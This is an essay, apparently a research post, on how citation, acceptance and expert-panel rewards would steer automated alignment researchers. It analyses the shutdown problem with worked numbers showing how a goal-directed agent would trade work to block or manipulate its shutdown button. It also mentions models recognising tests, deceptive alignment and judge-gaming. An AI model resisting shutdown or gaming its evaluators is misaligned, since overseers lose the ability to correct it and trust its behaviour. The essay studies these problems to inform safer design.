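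The 55 papers cite the 50 earlier papers on topic A 550 times, so each earlier paper receives 11 citations on average. The earlier papers on topic B average 9. The judge learns to predict two more citations for a paper on topic A than for one on topic B, although topic A's importance has not changed. If the reward is the expected number of citations and β is 5, training multiplies the ratio of topic A's share to topic B's by exp(2/5), about 1.49. Topic A's share rises to 65%, which widens the citation gap in the next judge's training data.

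| Round | Topic A's share at β = 20 | At β = 10 | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 57% | 60% | 65% |
| 3 | 59% | 65% | 80% |
| 4 | 59% | 69% | 94% |

As long as the changes are small, each one is about 10/β times as large as the one before, where 10 is the number of citations each paper makes. At β = 20 the changes halve each time, and topic A settles near 60%. At β = 5 they roughly double, and a chance difference of a few papers leaves one topic with almost everything.

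Human authors would weaken the loop if they ignored citations. For example, if people also wrote 100 papers per round and always split them evenly, the first citation gap would be one instead of two. If they followed citations too, they would strengthen the loop. Nobody has observed this loop in practice. The two existing citation-trained generators could not have started it, because no one carried out or published the ideas they wrote.

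### Progress or herding

Interpretability may also have grown because it became more useful. In 2025, Anthropic published an exercise in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden goal. In May 2026, it published natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into readable text. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method indicated that the model recognised a test in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in less than 1% of real-world traffic. The figures come from a company studying its own model, but results this useful to anyone relying on those benchmarks should attract more researchers.

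Concentrated effort can also produce tools that a scattered field would never build. Gemma Scope is worth training because hundreds of people can use it, whereas a similar collection for a topic with eight papers a year would have few users. A blog post about Chu and Evans's study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), finds their hypothesis plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can check for itself, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Some interpretability methods may be tools of this kind.

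An unusual idea may not be worth pursuing. Zhong and colleagues report that experts, comparing proposals without knowing who had written them, gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. Simply pushing automated researchers away from popular topics could therefore produce worse research.

To tell progress from herding, researchers could test interpretability on a task that does not depend on the field's own measures. For example, they could hide faults in several models and give two teams the same time and money to find them, one with interpretability tools and one that can only question the models. If the first team's advantage grows over the years, the additional papers have probably led to some progress. If the number of papers keeps doubling while the advantage stays the same, herding becomes the better explanation.

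The timing of the growth is less informative. The number of papers rose from 257 to 657 the year after Gemma Scope's release, which fits the idea that better tools led to more research, but a free tool makes papers easier to write whether or not they are useful.

Citation data would be more informative if corrected for a topic's growth. In the earlier example, dividing the average of 12.8 citations by the topic's 2.56-fold growth gives 5, the same as for a topic of constant size, so growth explained the whole advantage. If real interpretability papers still had an advantage after this correction, the cause would have to be something else, such as better results or famous laboratories.

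A developer building an automated researcher could train one judge on citations from before interpretability became popular and another on citations from after, then have both score the same old ideas, including some that later failed. If the newer judge scored all interpretability ideas higher than the older one did, by about the same amount, it would mostly have learned that the topic was popular. If it gave higher scores mainly to ideas that later proved useful, it would have learned something about which research works.

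## Agent foundations: conceptual work with little conference record

Agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents and their goals, hardly grew while interpretability grew almost tenfold. Its researchers ask what it means for a system to want something, make a decision or form a concept, usually without assuming that the system is a neural network. Most of this work is conceptual, meaning that it clarifies definitions, arguments or theory and cannot yet be tested directly by experiment.

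### The shutdown problem

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The third requirement makes the first two hard to meet, because an agent with goals usually has a reason to care whether it keeps running.

Suppose an agent gains 1 point for each day it works and values each further day at 90% of the day before. All its future work is then worth 9 points today (0.9 + 0.81 + …). If there is a 10% chance that someone will press the button tonight, blocking it is worth 0.9 points. A more patient agent, which values each further day at 99% of the day before, values its future work at 99 points and would give up as much as 9.9 points, or about ten days' work, to block the button.

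A designer could try to make the less patient agent indifferent to shutdown by giving it 9 points whenever it shuts down. But if its work becomes 10% more valuable, its future is worth 9.9 points and it has a reason to resist again, while if its work becomes 10% less valuable, its future is worth only 8.1 and it has a reason to get the button pressed.

Thornley's three theorems are much more general than this example but support the same conclusion. Thornley explains in a follow-up that, under some innocuous-seeming conditions, agents will rarely lack a preference about when they shut down. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button. In a discussion of *The Shutdown Problem* on the forum LessWrong, Thornley adds that the first theorem concerns situations where the agent can influence only the probability of shutdown. An agent that prefers one action to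 another in such a situation will work for or against its own shutdown, so a safe agent must have no preference between the actions.

A result in this field is therefore often a proof that several reasonable conditions together lead to bad behaviour. A safe design has to break at least one of the conditions, so researchers can consider whether an agent could do without each one. Other people can check the proofs, but they have to judge whether the conditions describe the systems developers will build. One critic also doubts that training could produce the unusual preferences a solution would need.

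### Why so little of it earns recognition

The shutdown problem has no leaderboard. If two researchers define "trying to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed" differently, they can't compare their definitions by scoring them on a test set.

An attempt may also take years. MATS, a fellowship programme for alignment researchers, says that theory typically takes longer than empirical work and expects many of its theory fellows to keep refining their results after the programme ends. It has found strong candidates in mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory. Most reviewers at machine-learning conferences have different training and may be unable to tell whether a theorem is important, but they will notice that the paper has no experiments.

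Citations are scarce as well. In Silva's count, the number of papers on the topic grew from about six a year to eight over five years, or about 6% a year. Under the assumptions of the earlier interpretability example, the average paper would receive 5.3 citations instead of 12.8.

Much of the work also appears in venues that a conference-based reward would not count. Thornley published the shutdown paper in *Philosophical Studies* and posted versions on forums, where critics questioned the theorems and got answers. The field also has its own meetings, such as ILIAD, a five-day event for more than 100 researchers in mathematical approaches to alignment, including agent foundations, which AI Safety Tracker lists for August 2026 in Berkeley. None of this counts as acceptance at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, and citation databases usually omit forum posts.

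Even surveys that include blog posts have trouble covering such work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* tries to include early and hard-to-read research but says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper on. Its *Theory* page lists ten papers under agent foundations and 55 more under eight neighbouring agendas, one of which is on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction or shutdown.

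### Do researchers drift towards easy problems?

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of how systems form concepts, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that researchers mostly work on easy problems instead of likely bottlenecks to humanity's survival. He compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Rewarding automated researchers for acceptance and citations would lead them to make much the same mistake.

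His explanation starts with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its developers' sensors mislead them. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge an answer. He produces something small but tangible, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

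Researchers can end up concentrated on problems that give quick results without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Suppose 50 people start on a quick problem and 50 on a slow one, and each year 80% of those on the quick problem stay with it, compared with 40% on the slow one. After three years, about 26 people are left on the quick problem and 3 on the slow one, even if the slow problem is ten times as important.

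Reinforcement learning would apply this selection much faster. An automated researcher that made Alice's attempt would learn something true about the problem but receive no reward, because the attempt produced no paper to submit. Training would make such attempts rarer. Fewer than one in ten might succeed, but a success could be worth more than everything Bob writes. A reward based on citations would reflect that difference only if other researchers recognized it.

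Wentworth also thinks people flinch from hard problems. In his example, a newcomer called Carol wonders how to manage without accurate sensors, sees no way to begin, returns within seconds to an easier question, and then finds a reason for doing so. Wentworth acknowledges that this part is speculation about what other people are thinking, and he gives no data for it.

His premise that most of the field works on the wrong problems is also open to dispute. He takes it as given and links to other posts for the arguments. He acknowledges that selection would concentrate people on easy problems whether or not those were the right ones, so his model can explain the field's focus without showing that the focus is mistaken. Alice's failure may even have been useful information, because if nobody can make progress on a problem yet, sending a hundred more people to work on it would achieve little.

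Wentworth replies that some people do make progress, especially physicists, who he says tend to see ways to approach problems where others see none. He thinks the work requires roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, and he blames the shortage of such people on recruitment from student clubs. He would like them to form a community mostly separate from the current field, with its own venues. If he is right that the obstacle is skill, a sufficiently capable automated researcher might make progress on these problems, but not if its training had already taught it to avoid them.

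### Whether anyone can tell good conceptual work from bad

Wentworth thinks one excuse people use to avoid hard problems is that they are only trying to make near-term AI safe, and those AIs can then solve the rest. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a careful version of that plan in an essay on automating alignment research.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can judge some research by tracking a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In most empirical science, they also have to interpret experiments and decide what to try next, but new data or a formal proof can eventually correct their mistakes. In what he calls conceptual research, data and proofs help little, and people can only think and argue. His examples include philosophy, futurism, and alignment work on threat models, overall strategies and the nature of agency.

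He argues that much alignment research is ordinary empirical science, which people have a good record of evaluating. They have been much worse at evaluating philosophy and futurism, as decades-long disagreements show. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano. If experts can't agree on whose research is right, a judge trained on their verdicts will partly learn which side had more reviewers.

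Mathematics only partly solves this. A proof assistant could check Thornley's theorems, but not whether Thornley's definition of an agent captures what matters. Carlsmith says that much of what formal alignment work is supposed to contribute is the formalisation itself, and no formal method can check whether a formalisation is adequate. So an automated researcher rewarded for verified proofs could prove hundreds of theorems about agents unlike any that people will build.

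Carlsmith proposes automating empirical work first and using it to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. Automated researchers could run large numbers of experiments on using AI systems to help people judge difficult answers. They could also study how a model trained on questions with checkable answers behaves on questions without them, and use interpretability to look for signs that it is misleading people. He is cautiously optimistic that developers could build AI systems as good at alignment research as top human experts without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. He still expects conceptual advances to matter on the way to safe superintelligence.

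He also sees limits to the plan. A crowd of average online workers probably couldn't judge a novel piece of string theory, even if it were broken into small tasks and AI systems debated the relevant points for them. Human experts might be equally unable to judge work far beyond their own.

One critic thinks Carlsmith draws the line in the wrong place, because ordinary science already depends on conceptual insight. The critic looked up how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found figures of about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. In the critic's view, the shorter figure measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between cells, and people using it wrongly assumed that reabsorption was the cause. Repeating the measurement would give 1 millisecond every time, so someone has to notice the hidden assumption to find the error.

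Carlsmith agrees that science needs such thinking, but his category depends on how people evaluate a claim, not on how they come up with it. Once somebody suggests that the chemical drifts away before cells absorb it, an experiment can probably test that. Relativity was also a conceptual breakthrough, and it made testable predictions. The critic answers that a person can confirm a flaw an AI system points out, but not a report that nothing is missing.

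The critic's last point seems right, and it also applies to a recognition reward. Athalye and colleagues, for example, earned both acceptance and citations by re-testing published defences. Such a reward can therefore encourage conceptual insight when the insight leads to an experiment with a clear outcome, but it cannot penalise an automated researcher for a hidden assumption that nobody notices.

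If Carlsmith is right about the order of work, favouring empirical problems may do little harm at first. But his plan has a second stage, and an automated researcher would have no reason to begin it if the reward kept favouring empirical papers.

### How far to trust an argument without a test

Ren and colleagues would be less troubled by a shortage of conceptual papers. As well as measuring safety benchmarks, they criticise what they call alignment theory, the practice of reasoning from large, distant risks down to problems for machine-learning researchers. They conclude that it is "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research".

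For most areas, Ren and colleagues list plausible arguments for and against a link with general capability. Resistance to attack, for example, might be separate from capability because it concerns rare worst cases while capability concerns average ones, or it might improve with capability because a truly intelligent system wouldn't fall for simple tricks. When they measured the correlation, it depended on the test. Scores on ANLI, a set of language questions chosen to fool older models, had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while scores on jailbreak tests correlated negatively, even though the argument about worst cases applied equally to both.

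This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on long chains of verbal reasoning. If people can't use such reasoning to predict a correlation that someone could measure in an afternoon, there is less reason to trust it about superintelligent systems that nobody can observe.

But the evidence is narrower than the conclusion. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the paper, wrote the lists of arguments, and nobody asked alignment theorists to predict the correlations in advance. The arguments also concern which machine-learning topics to work on, whereas Thornley's theorems are not about benchmarks. Ren and colleagues themselves say that speculation can help identify possible failures, and they give the example of corrigibility, which includes the shutdown problem.

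Measurement doesn't remove the need for argument either. Ren and colleagues sensibly recommend that safety researchers concentrate on flaws that will remain or emerge as models grow, but identifying those flaws requires predictions about models that don't exist yet. A correlation across 26 existing models can inform those predictions but can't settle them.

### Bias or a fair verdict on slow progress?

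Perhaps agent foundations gets little recognition because it has achieved little. A discussion under *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes one small theory group with about two full-time people, whose output was "mostly exposition" because it was early days. Philosophers have often argued for decades without reaching agreement, and the same could easily happen in a field without tests.

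The paper counts can't establish this, though. The 27 accepted papers are weak evidence of what reviewers think of the field, because people probably submitted few. The counts also depend on how many people work in each field. By one rough estimate for 2025, between 50 and 100 people produced 44 papers and posts on sparse autoencoders and similar methods, while between one and ten people produced ten on natural abstractions, Wentworth's own area, so output per person was no lower in the theoretical field. These figures are uncertain and measure writing rather than progress, but they suggest that agent foundations is small mainly because few people work on it.

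Claims that were once purely conceptual but that researchers can now test would provide better evidence. Carlsmith says parts of the discussion of deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might behave well in training to hide its real goals, have become testable in this way. The record of accepted papers introduced in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* has almost no papers on scheming from its early years, so a reward based on conference papers would have given almost nothing to the people who worked out the early arguments.

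That example favours the bias explanation, but it is easy to remember the arguments that led somewhere and forget those that didn't. A fair study would draw a random sample of conceptual claims from, say, 2015 to 2020, have people who don't know the citation counts decide which are now testable, and test those. If many claims held up despite receiving little recognition at the time, the recognition was biased or at least late. If most failed, or still had no test after ten years, the low recognition would seem more deserved.

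A forecasting contest could test Ren and colleagues' criticism directly. Alignment theorists and empirical researchers would predict how new safety benchmarks will correlate with capability before anyone runs them. If the theorists did no better than chance, that would count against using their arguments to choose benchmarks, though not against their theorems.

The theorems about the shutdown problem should make it easier to design a safe agent. To test this, one team could design agents using Thornley's conditions while an equally skilled team works without them. A third group would then check whether the agents interfere with their shutdown buttons in situations that neither team had seen. If the agents designed with the theorems interfered less, that would be hard to explain unless the theory had made progress. The opposite result would be weaker evidence, because current agents may be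 too simple for the theorems to matter.

### Rare topics that experiments can reach

The record of accepted papers includes only 34 on scheming and deception, 9 on control and 5 on model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave). Researchers can run experiments on all three and report the results as numbers, much as they do for jailbreaks, so these areas are not further examples of neglected theory.

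Few papers in the conference record study scheming, largely because the topic is new. If it keeps growing, a reward for acceptance and citations might soon favour it without any correction.

Control papers seem to appear mostly outside the three conferences. A rough count for 2025 gives 22 papers on the subject, more than twice as many as the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. Some of the 22 may still reach a conference. A developer could measure recognition for a topic like this better by counting preprints, workshop papers and laboratory reports.

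The figure for model organisms may partly reflect the compilers' decision to give each safety paper a single topic. A study that trains a model to deceive people could be counted under scheming, and one that tests an interpretability method on such a model could be counted under interpretability. Rereading the abstracts and allowing several topics per paper would show how many model organism papers were counted under other topics.

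None of these changes would do much for agent foundations. Counting forum posts would make more of the work visible, but a judge would still have to tell good posts from bad ones, and waiting helps only if the claims eventually become testable. The field lacks readers who can assess it, which is an argument for specialist venues such as the *Alignment* journal. Extra weight for rare topics could easily go to work that reviewers can already assess. If the bonus were inversely proportional to the number of accepted papers on a topic, a paper on model organisms would get a bonus 5.4 times as large as one on agent foundations, although reviewers can already judge it by its experiments.

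## Expert judgement in place of field-wide recognition

If conferences lack reviewers who can assess agent foundations and other small fields, a developer could ask people who can. The judge would then predict which ideas experienced alignment researchers consider worth pursuing, instead of which papers machine-learning researchers will accept and cite. A topic would no longer gain from having a large audience. But a few people's opinions would count for much more, so it matters who they are and whether they agree.

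The most detailed evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark released in August 2026. Ten researchers scored proposals for AI safety projects, and the benchmark tested whether language models could predict the researchers' preferences. It was built to measure models, but a developer could also train a judge on the same kind of data.

### How the proposals reached the panel

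Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote the proposals, but human ideas shaped them. Baig and colleagues began with 93 projects that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to research fellows. All were empirical, and each was meant to take one or two people four months. Claude read the pitches and wrote questions that might have motivated them, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Baig's group added some questions of its own and kept 45.

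Claude wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a grader model kept 20. Another model rated how similar each of the 20 was to the closest human pitch. An AI agent then picked three per question, using similarity as its measure of quality while trying to keep the set varied. The group reports that selecting for similarity made the proposals better but less novel. The panel therefore saw 135 short proposals that were fairly close to what three organisations were already doing.

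### Ten minutes per proposal

The ten researchers came from MATS and from Constellation, a research centre, and had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher) and stated their confidence for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal.

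Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, close to chance. Afterwards, strongly confident preferences matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% when the two scores also differed by at least two points, though only 18 preferences met that condition. Preferences with weak or medium confidence stayed near chance.

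Baig and colleagues also used a model to sort 129 disagreements from the discussions by cause. In 17% of them, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone didn't know about earlier work. Discussion can fix these mistakes. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. These last two groups, 44% of the total, matter most for problem choice, and reading the proposal more closely won't settle them.

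### Does the filter remove contested problems?

The final benchmark includes a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal may appear in more than ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

The filter selects strongly held opinions regardless of whether other researchers agree, so the benchmark includes some contested pairs. On 16 of the 92 pairs, the other researchers' scores mostly went against the strongly held opinion, and on another 6 they were evenly split.

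To estimate overall agreement, the group drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label, then checked whether the scores gave the same order as the label. They did 77% of the time. If the group had chosen at random which pairs to drop under the ten-pair limit, the figure would have been between 70% and 82%. Four proposals reached the limit, and agreement was about 70% on the 52 pairs that didn't include them. Nobody carried out the projects, so nobody knows whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

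The filter removes topics that the panel felt unsure about. The instructions let researchers skip questions outside their expertise and told them to focus on those where they could form preferences that "an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with". After discussion, only 65 of 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question involved a strongly confident preference. A problem that few people on the panel know well will rarely produce a label, however important it is. The judge will then have to extrapolate from its training on familiar topics.

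The filter also over-represents confident researchers. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, one of them 38, and four supplied none. A judge trained on these labels would mostly learn those two researchers' preferences. In the wider data, other researchers agreed with the most frequent contributor's strongly confident preferences 62% of the time, slightly below the average of 68%.

### What such a panel would teach

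The human pitches were about AI control, model organisms and scalable oversight. The main conferences have accepted very few papers on the first two, so a reward based on this panel could direct automated researchers to topics that acceptance data barely cover. I think this is the best argument for using experts, because people who work on a young topic can recognise a good idea before it has a citation record.

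The areas did not include agent foundations, though, so a judge trained on these labels could only guess at the value of a decision theory proposal. The scale also reflects one organisation's priorities, since the instructions describe a top score as the sort of idea that would make a good post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. A reward based on these labels would replace the preferences of a large field with those of a few closely connected organisations.

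Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their ten researchers may not be representative. High agreement among them can't resolve this, because people with similar training can share blind spots. Someone could give the same 135 proposals to academic security researchers, theorists and philosophers of science. If their preferences matched the original panel's about as well as the panel's members matched one another, the labels would reflect more than one community's habits. Learning how experts compare conceptual proposals with empirical ones would also require adding conceptual proposals to the set.

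The panel may be more willing than a conference to back difficult work. The group used five language models to compare the proposals in each pair for importance, tractability and novelty. The researchers tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as more novel, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51, and less tractable. The preference for less tractable proposals may partly reflect the instructions, which said that a good idea need not fit the time limit exactly because its scope could change later. But like a citation judge, a panel that only reads proposals doesn't find out which plans fail.

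### Models can't yet replace the panel

As with citations, a model would have to stand in for the experts during training. Of the 19 models in the study, Claude Fable 5 did best, matching 60% of the labels. A model guessing at random on 92 pairs would do that well about 4% of the time, and if all 19 guessed independently, at least one would do that well about half the time.

Fable 5 may still have some real ability to predict expert opinion, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer. It also reached 62% on the 52 pairs that included none of the four most frequent proposals. GPT-5.4 predicted citations well without special training, though on an easier test. It seems that developers can already get a model that predicts recognition well enough to use, but not yet one that does the same for expert opinion.

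Asking language models to reward important safety work would not solve this. The models' ratings of importance correlated at 0.56 to 0.83 with their own preferences between proposals, but only at 0.07 to 0.23 with the researchers' preferences.

Examples of the researchers' earlier scores helped some models and not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often looked for simple patterns, such as which techniques a person liked. One model's explanation mentioned a researcher's low scores for proposals that relied heavily on synthetic data. A judge that learned this kind of rule could steer an automated researcher away from a whole class of methods because of a few low scores.

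More labels would probably help, but each one takes roughly an hour of researchers' time, since the schedule for this study adds up to about 90 hours for 92 final labels. At that rate, producing as many labels as there are pairs in Tong and colleagues' citation data (720,341) would take about 400 working years. Loosening the filter would produce many more labels per hour, but most of them would be preferences that other researchers shared no more often than chance.

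### Proposals that only look good

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals in the first round of selection for the Anthropic Fellows Program without telling the selectors that a model had written them. They had chosen the two from 40 and lightly edited their style. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that they were AI-written. The group thinks this partly shows that models can write good proposals and partly reflects the limits of quick human review.

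Both explanations matter for a reward. In training, a model writes thousands of proposals, and those with a flaw that readers miss receive the same reward as those without one. The 17% figure for misreadings doesn't show how often this would happen, because it covers only mistakes that led to a disagreement and so leaves out flaws that both readers missed. Longer reading would catch some of these flaws, and running a small part of the project would catch others, but both would make each label more expensive.

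### Learning one researcher's taste

A developer could also skip the panel and learn from a single person. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 ideas for 400 research requests from many fields. Two PhD researchers each rated all the ideas from −2 to 2, and three language models rated them separately. *TIGER* then trained a judge for each of the five raters and used it to reward an idea generator for that rater.

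At TASTE's pace of six minutes of reading per idea, one person could produce 2,000 ratings in 200 hours, or about five working weeks. Even a field with ten researchers could spare that much time. Somebody who understands agent foundations could train a judge for that field, although nothing would then correct that person's mistakes.

On new requests, the judge trained on the first PhD researcher's ratings predicted that researcher's preferences 77% of the time, and the judge trained on the second researcher's ratings predicted them 75% of the time. For the second researcher's preferences, the second judge was right 80% of the time and the first judge 75%. Judges trained on the language models' ratings predicted the two researchers' preferences only 46% to 67% of the time, though they also received different inputs. The two researchers seem to agree far more than those in TASTE. But the ideas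 came from five models of very different strength, so the two may agree partly because both could spot the better model's work.

Small differences in taste may grow during training. Judges trained on ratings from Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted each other's preferences about 91% of the time. Yet each model preferred its own generator's ideas to the other's in 19 of 30 comparisons. That could be chance, but it is what one would expect if training magnifies small differences in reward.

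Gu and colleagues also tried to stop the generator from winning through polished writing. Another model rewrites each idea in plain language before the judge sees it, and a quality model scores the original from 0 to 4 on faithfulness, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The reward is:

reward = taste score − quality penalties − format and length penalties

Each missing quality point lowers an idea's score by 0.25. Suppose the researcher's judge gives one idea 1.5 and another 1.0. If the quality model gives the first idea only 1 out of 4 for feasibility and takes no other points off either idea, the first scores 0.75 and ranks below the second. The quality model is instructed to accept purely theoretical studies, but to reserve the lowest feasibility score for proposals that can't be carried out or whose main claim can't be evaluated. An argument about what it means for a system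 to have goals could easily lose feasibility points, even if the chosen researcher loved it.

The group tested each part by training versions of the system without it. GPT-5.6 Terra, the model whose taste the generator was learning, compared the results. The full system beat the version without the quality model in 69 of 76 comparisons and the version without the learned taste in 51. It beat the version without rewriting in 45, which is too close to half to show that rewriting helps. Rewriting can remove exaggerated wording but not a plausible argument with a hidden error.

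There is also little evidence yet that people prefer the results. The two PhD researchers chose their own generator's idea over one from GPT-4.1, an older model, in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons. Either result could be due to chance. As in Kale and colleagues' system, training compared ideas only with others for the same request, so it affected the choice of method but not the choice of problem.

Training a separate judge for each expert could still help with problem choice if a developer did not average the judges' scores. Suppose ten experts all give problem A a 3. Two of them give problem B a 5, and the other eight give it a 2. B averages 2.6, so a judge trained on the averages would favour A. If each expert's judge directed a tenth of the effort instead, B would get 20% of it. This would preserve minority views, including the occasional bad one.

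### A journal with paid reviewers

Journal reviewers can check proofs and experiments that don't yet exist when a panel reads a proposal. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, aims to publish work that improves scientific and conceptual understanding, with less emphasis on raising benchmark scores. Its founders want a place to publish the "often difficult-to-evaluate foundational work" that long-term progress relies on.

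Reviewers for the Alignment Journal will mainly ask whether a paper is theoretically sound and deepens understanding. The founders don't want reviewers to be too certain about a paper's long-term effect on the world. This is sensible for a journal, but it would make acceptance weak evidence of how much a problem matters for safety.

The founders plan to choose reviewers for each paper from the whole research community and pay them roughly $500 to $2,000. Under one proposed scheme, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 per page, with double pay for an excellent review. Reviewers also earn $100 for each week they finish before the four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. Reviewers stay anonymous during review, but the journal publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper.

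One reviewer also writes a public abstract that sets out the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The founders tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series. One paper there was about when an agent that follows updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice, would trust itself enough not to rewrite itself. The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. He thought the paper's value was in clarifying what makes a decision problem fair.

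A judge trained on such text could learn why a paper without experiments is worth reading, which it can't learn from the decision to accept or reject alone. But the journal will publish these abstracts only for accepted papers. The journal plans to announce papers under review, so outsiders could work out which submissions never appeared, but they wouldn't learn what was wrong with them.

For agent foundations, acceptance at the Alignment Journal would probably be a better reward than acceptance at NeurIPS, because the reviewers could follow the argument. But it is too early to use it. The journal has begun by inviting selected authors to submit and plans to open submissions to everyone in October. Its founders consider about $3,000 per paper a reasonable amount to spend on reviewers. At that price, reviewing 4,189 papers, the number Weng and colleagues used to train their judge, would cost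 about $12.6 million.

In the meantime, a developer could use the journal as an occasional check. With the editors' agreement, the developer could submit a few papers that its judge rated highly and a few that it rated poorly. If the reviewers saw no difference between the two groups, the automated researcher would probably have learned to get high ratings from the judge rather than to do good work.

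### When automated researchers aim at the journal

If automated researchers submitted 100 papers a week, reviewing them all would cost about $300,000 a week and require far more experts than a small field has. The editors would have to reject most papers before any expert read them, so the automated researchers would in effect be trained to pass the editors' initial checks.

The Alignment Journal plans to let authors and reviewers use language models freely. It is also developing a tool to find errors that an editor can quickly confirm, and may later return flagged papers to their authors automatically. Editors will probably see a warning when a text looks machine-written, though they won't reject a paper for that alone. Training an automated researcher to pass these checks would usefully reduce its obvious errors, but would also teach it to sound less like a machine, which isn't useful.

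Neither check measures whether the problem was worth studying, and AI reviewers seem weak at judging that. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of its 22,977 fully reviewed submissions one AI review. In a survey summarised by the Alignment Journal, respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. But the most common complaint was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to find, and 49% said it had missed things that people would catch.

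A journal could therefore use AI reviews to reject unsound papers and save its experts for judging which papers are important. That would work only while there were few enough sound papers for people to read. Beyond that point, the editors could limit how many papers each developer may submit, which would force developers to choose their best work themselves. Or they could let models decide which problems matter. The journal's founders have drawn attention to *Mirror*, a fully automated journal in which language models carry out and write up all the research. Its subject is interpretability, already the most popular topic among accepted papers.

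## Paying more for neglected problems and waiting longer to judge

Expert panels and specialist journals change who judges the research. A developer could instead keep a judge trained on acceptance and citations but correct its scores. One correction is to raise the reward for work on problems that few people study, and the other is to wait several years before deciding which papers were good.

### A weight for rare topics

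The simplest way to favour rare topics is to multiply each paper's reward by a weight that falls as the topic's share of papers rises:

weight = (1 / share)^α

The exponent α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0, every topic has a weight of 1, so the correction has no effect. The table shows the weights calculated from the accepted record, each as a multiple of interpretability's weight.

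| Topic | Papers | Weight at α = 0.5 | Weight at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 4.4 | 19 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Control | 9 | 8.5 | 73 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 11 | 131 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 18 | about 330 |

At α = 1, the number of papers on a topic doesn't affect the topic's total reward. If reviewers and readers received all papers equally well, each of the 17 topics would get 5.9% of the reward, so interpretability's 657 papers would earn as much in total as the 27 on agent foundations or the two on AI welfare. At α = 0.5, interpretability would get 16% instead of its current 28%, and agent foundations 3.3% instead of 1.2%.

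The weights of the smallest topics are unstable. At α = 1, a third paper on AI welfare, or a single mistake by the classifier, would cut that topic's weight by a third, while one more interpretability paper would cut interpretability's weight by only 0.15%. A developer could steady the weights by adding, say, 50 to every topic's paper count before computing them. An AI-welfare paper would then have about 14 times the weight of an interpretability paper, and a third one would lower the topic's weight by only 2%.

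### How strong the weight should be

A small α is enough if the weight only has to cancel the advantage that popular topics have with reviewers and readers. Acceptance rates in Xu and colleagues' data differ by a factor of 2.5 at most. For citations, *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) found that papers in areas it classed as trendy were 1.6 times as likely as those in consolidating areas to be among the most-cited quarter of their subfield and year. An α of about 0.15 would give agent foundations a 1.6-fold advantage over interpretability, and an α of about 0.3 would give it a 2.5-fold advantage. Both values are well below 1, though they are only a rough guide because economics is a different field and a trendy area need not be a large one.

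A larger α needs another justification, which is that the next paper on a crowded problem adds less than the next paper on a neglected one. If every doubling of the number of papers on a problem brings the same amount of progress, the value of one more paper is proportional to 1/(number of papers), which is the weight at α = 1. If progress grows with the square root of the number of papers, α should be 0.5. Nobody knows which curve fits alignment research, and the first few papers on a problem may achieve less than the next few because they have no methods to build on.

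A weight can also stop a reward from pouring all effort into one topic, if the developer bases it on the automated researcher's own output and keeps updating it. As effort moves to the topic that pays more, that topic's weight falls. With a weak penalty for drift, the movement stops when both topics pay the same per paper:

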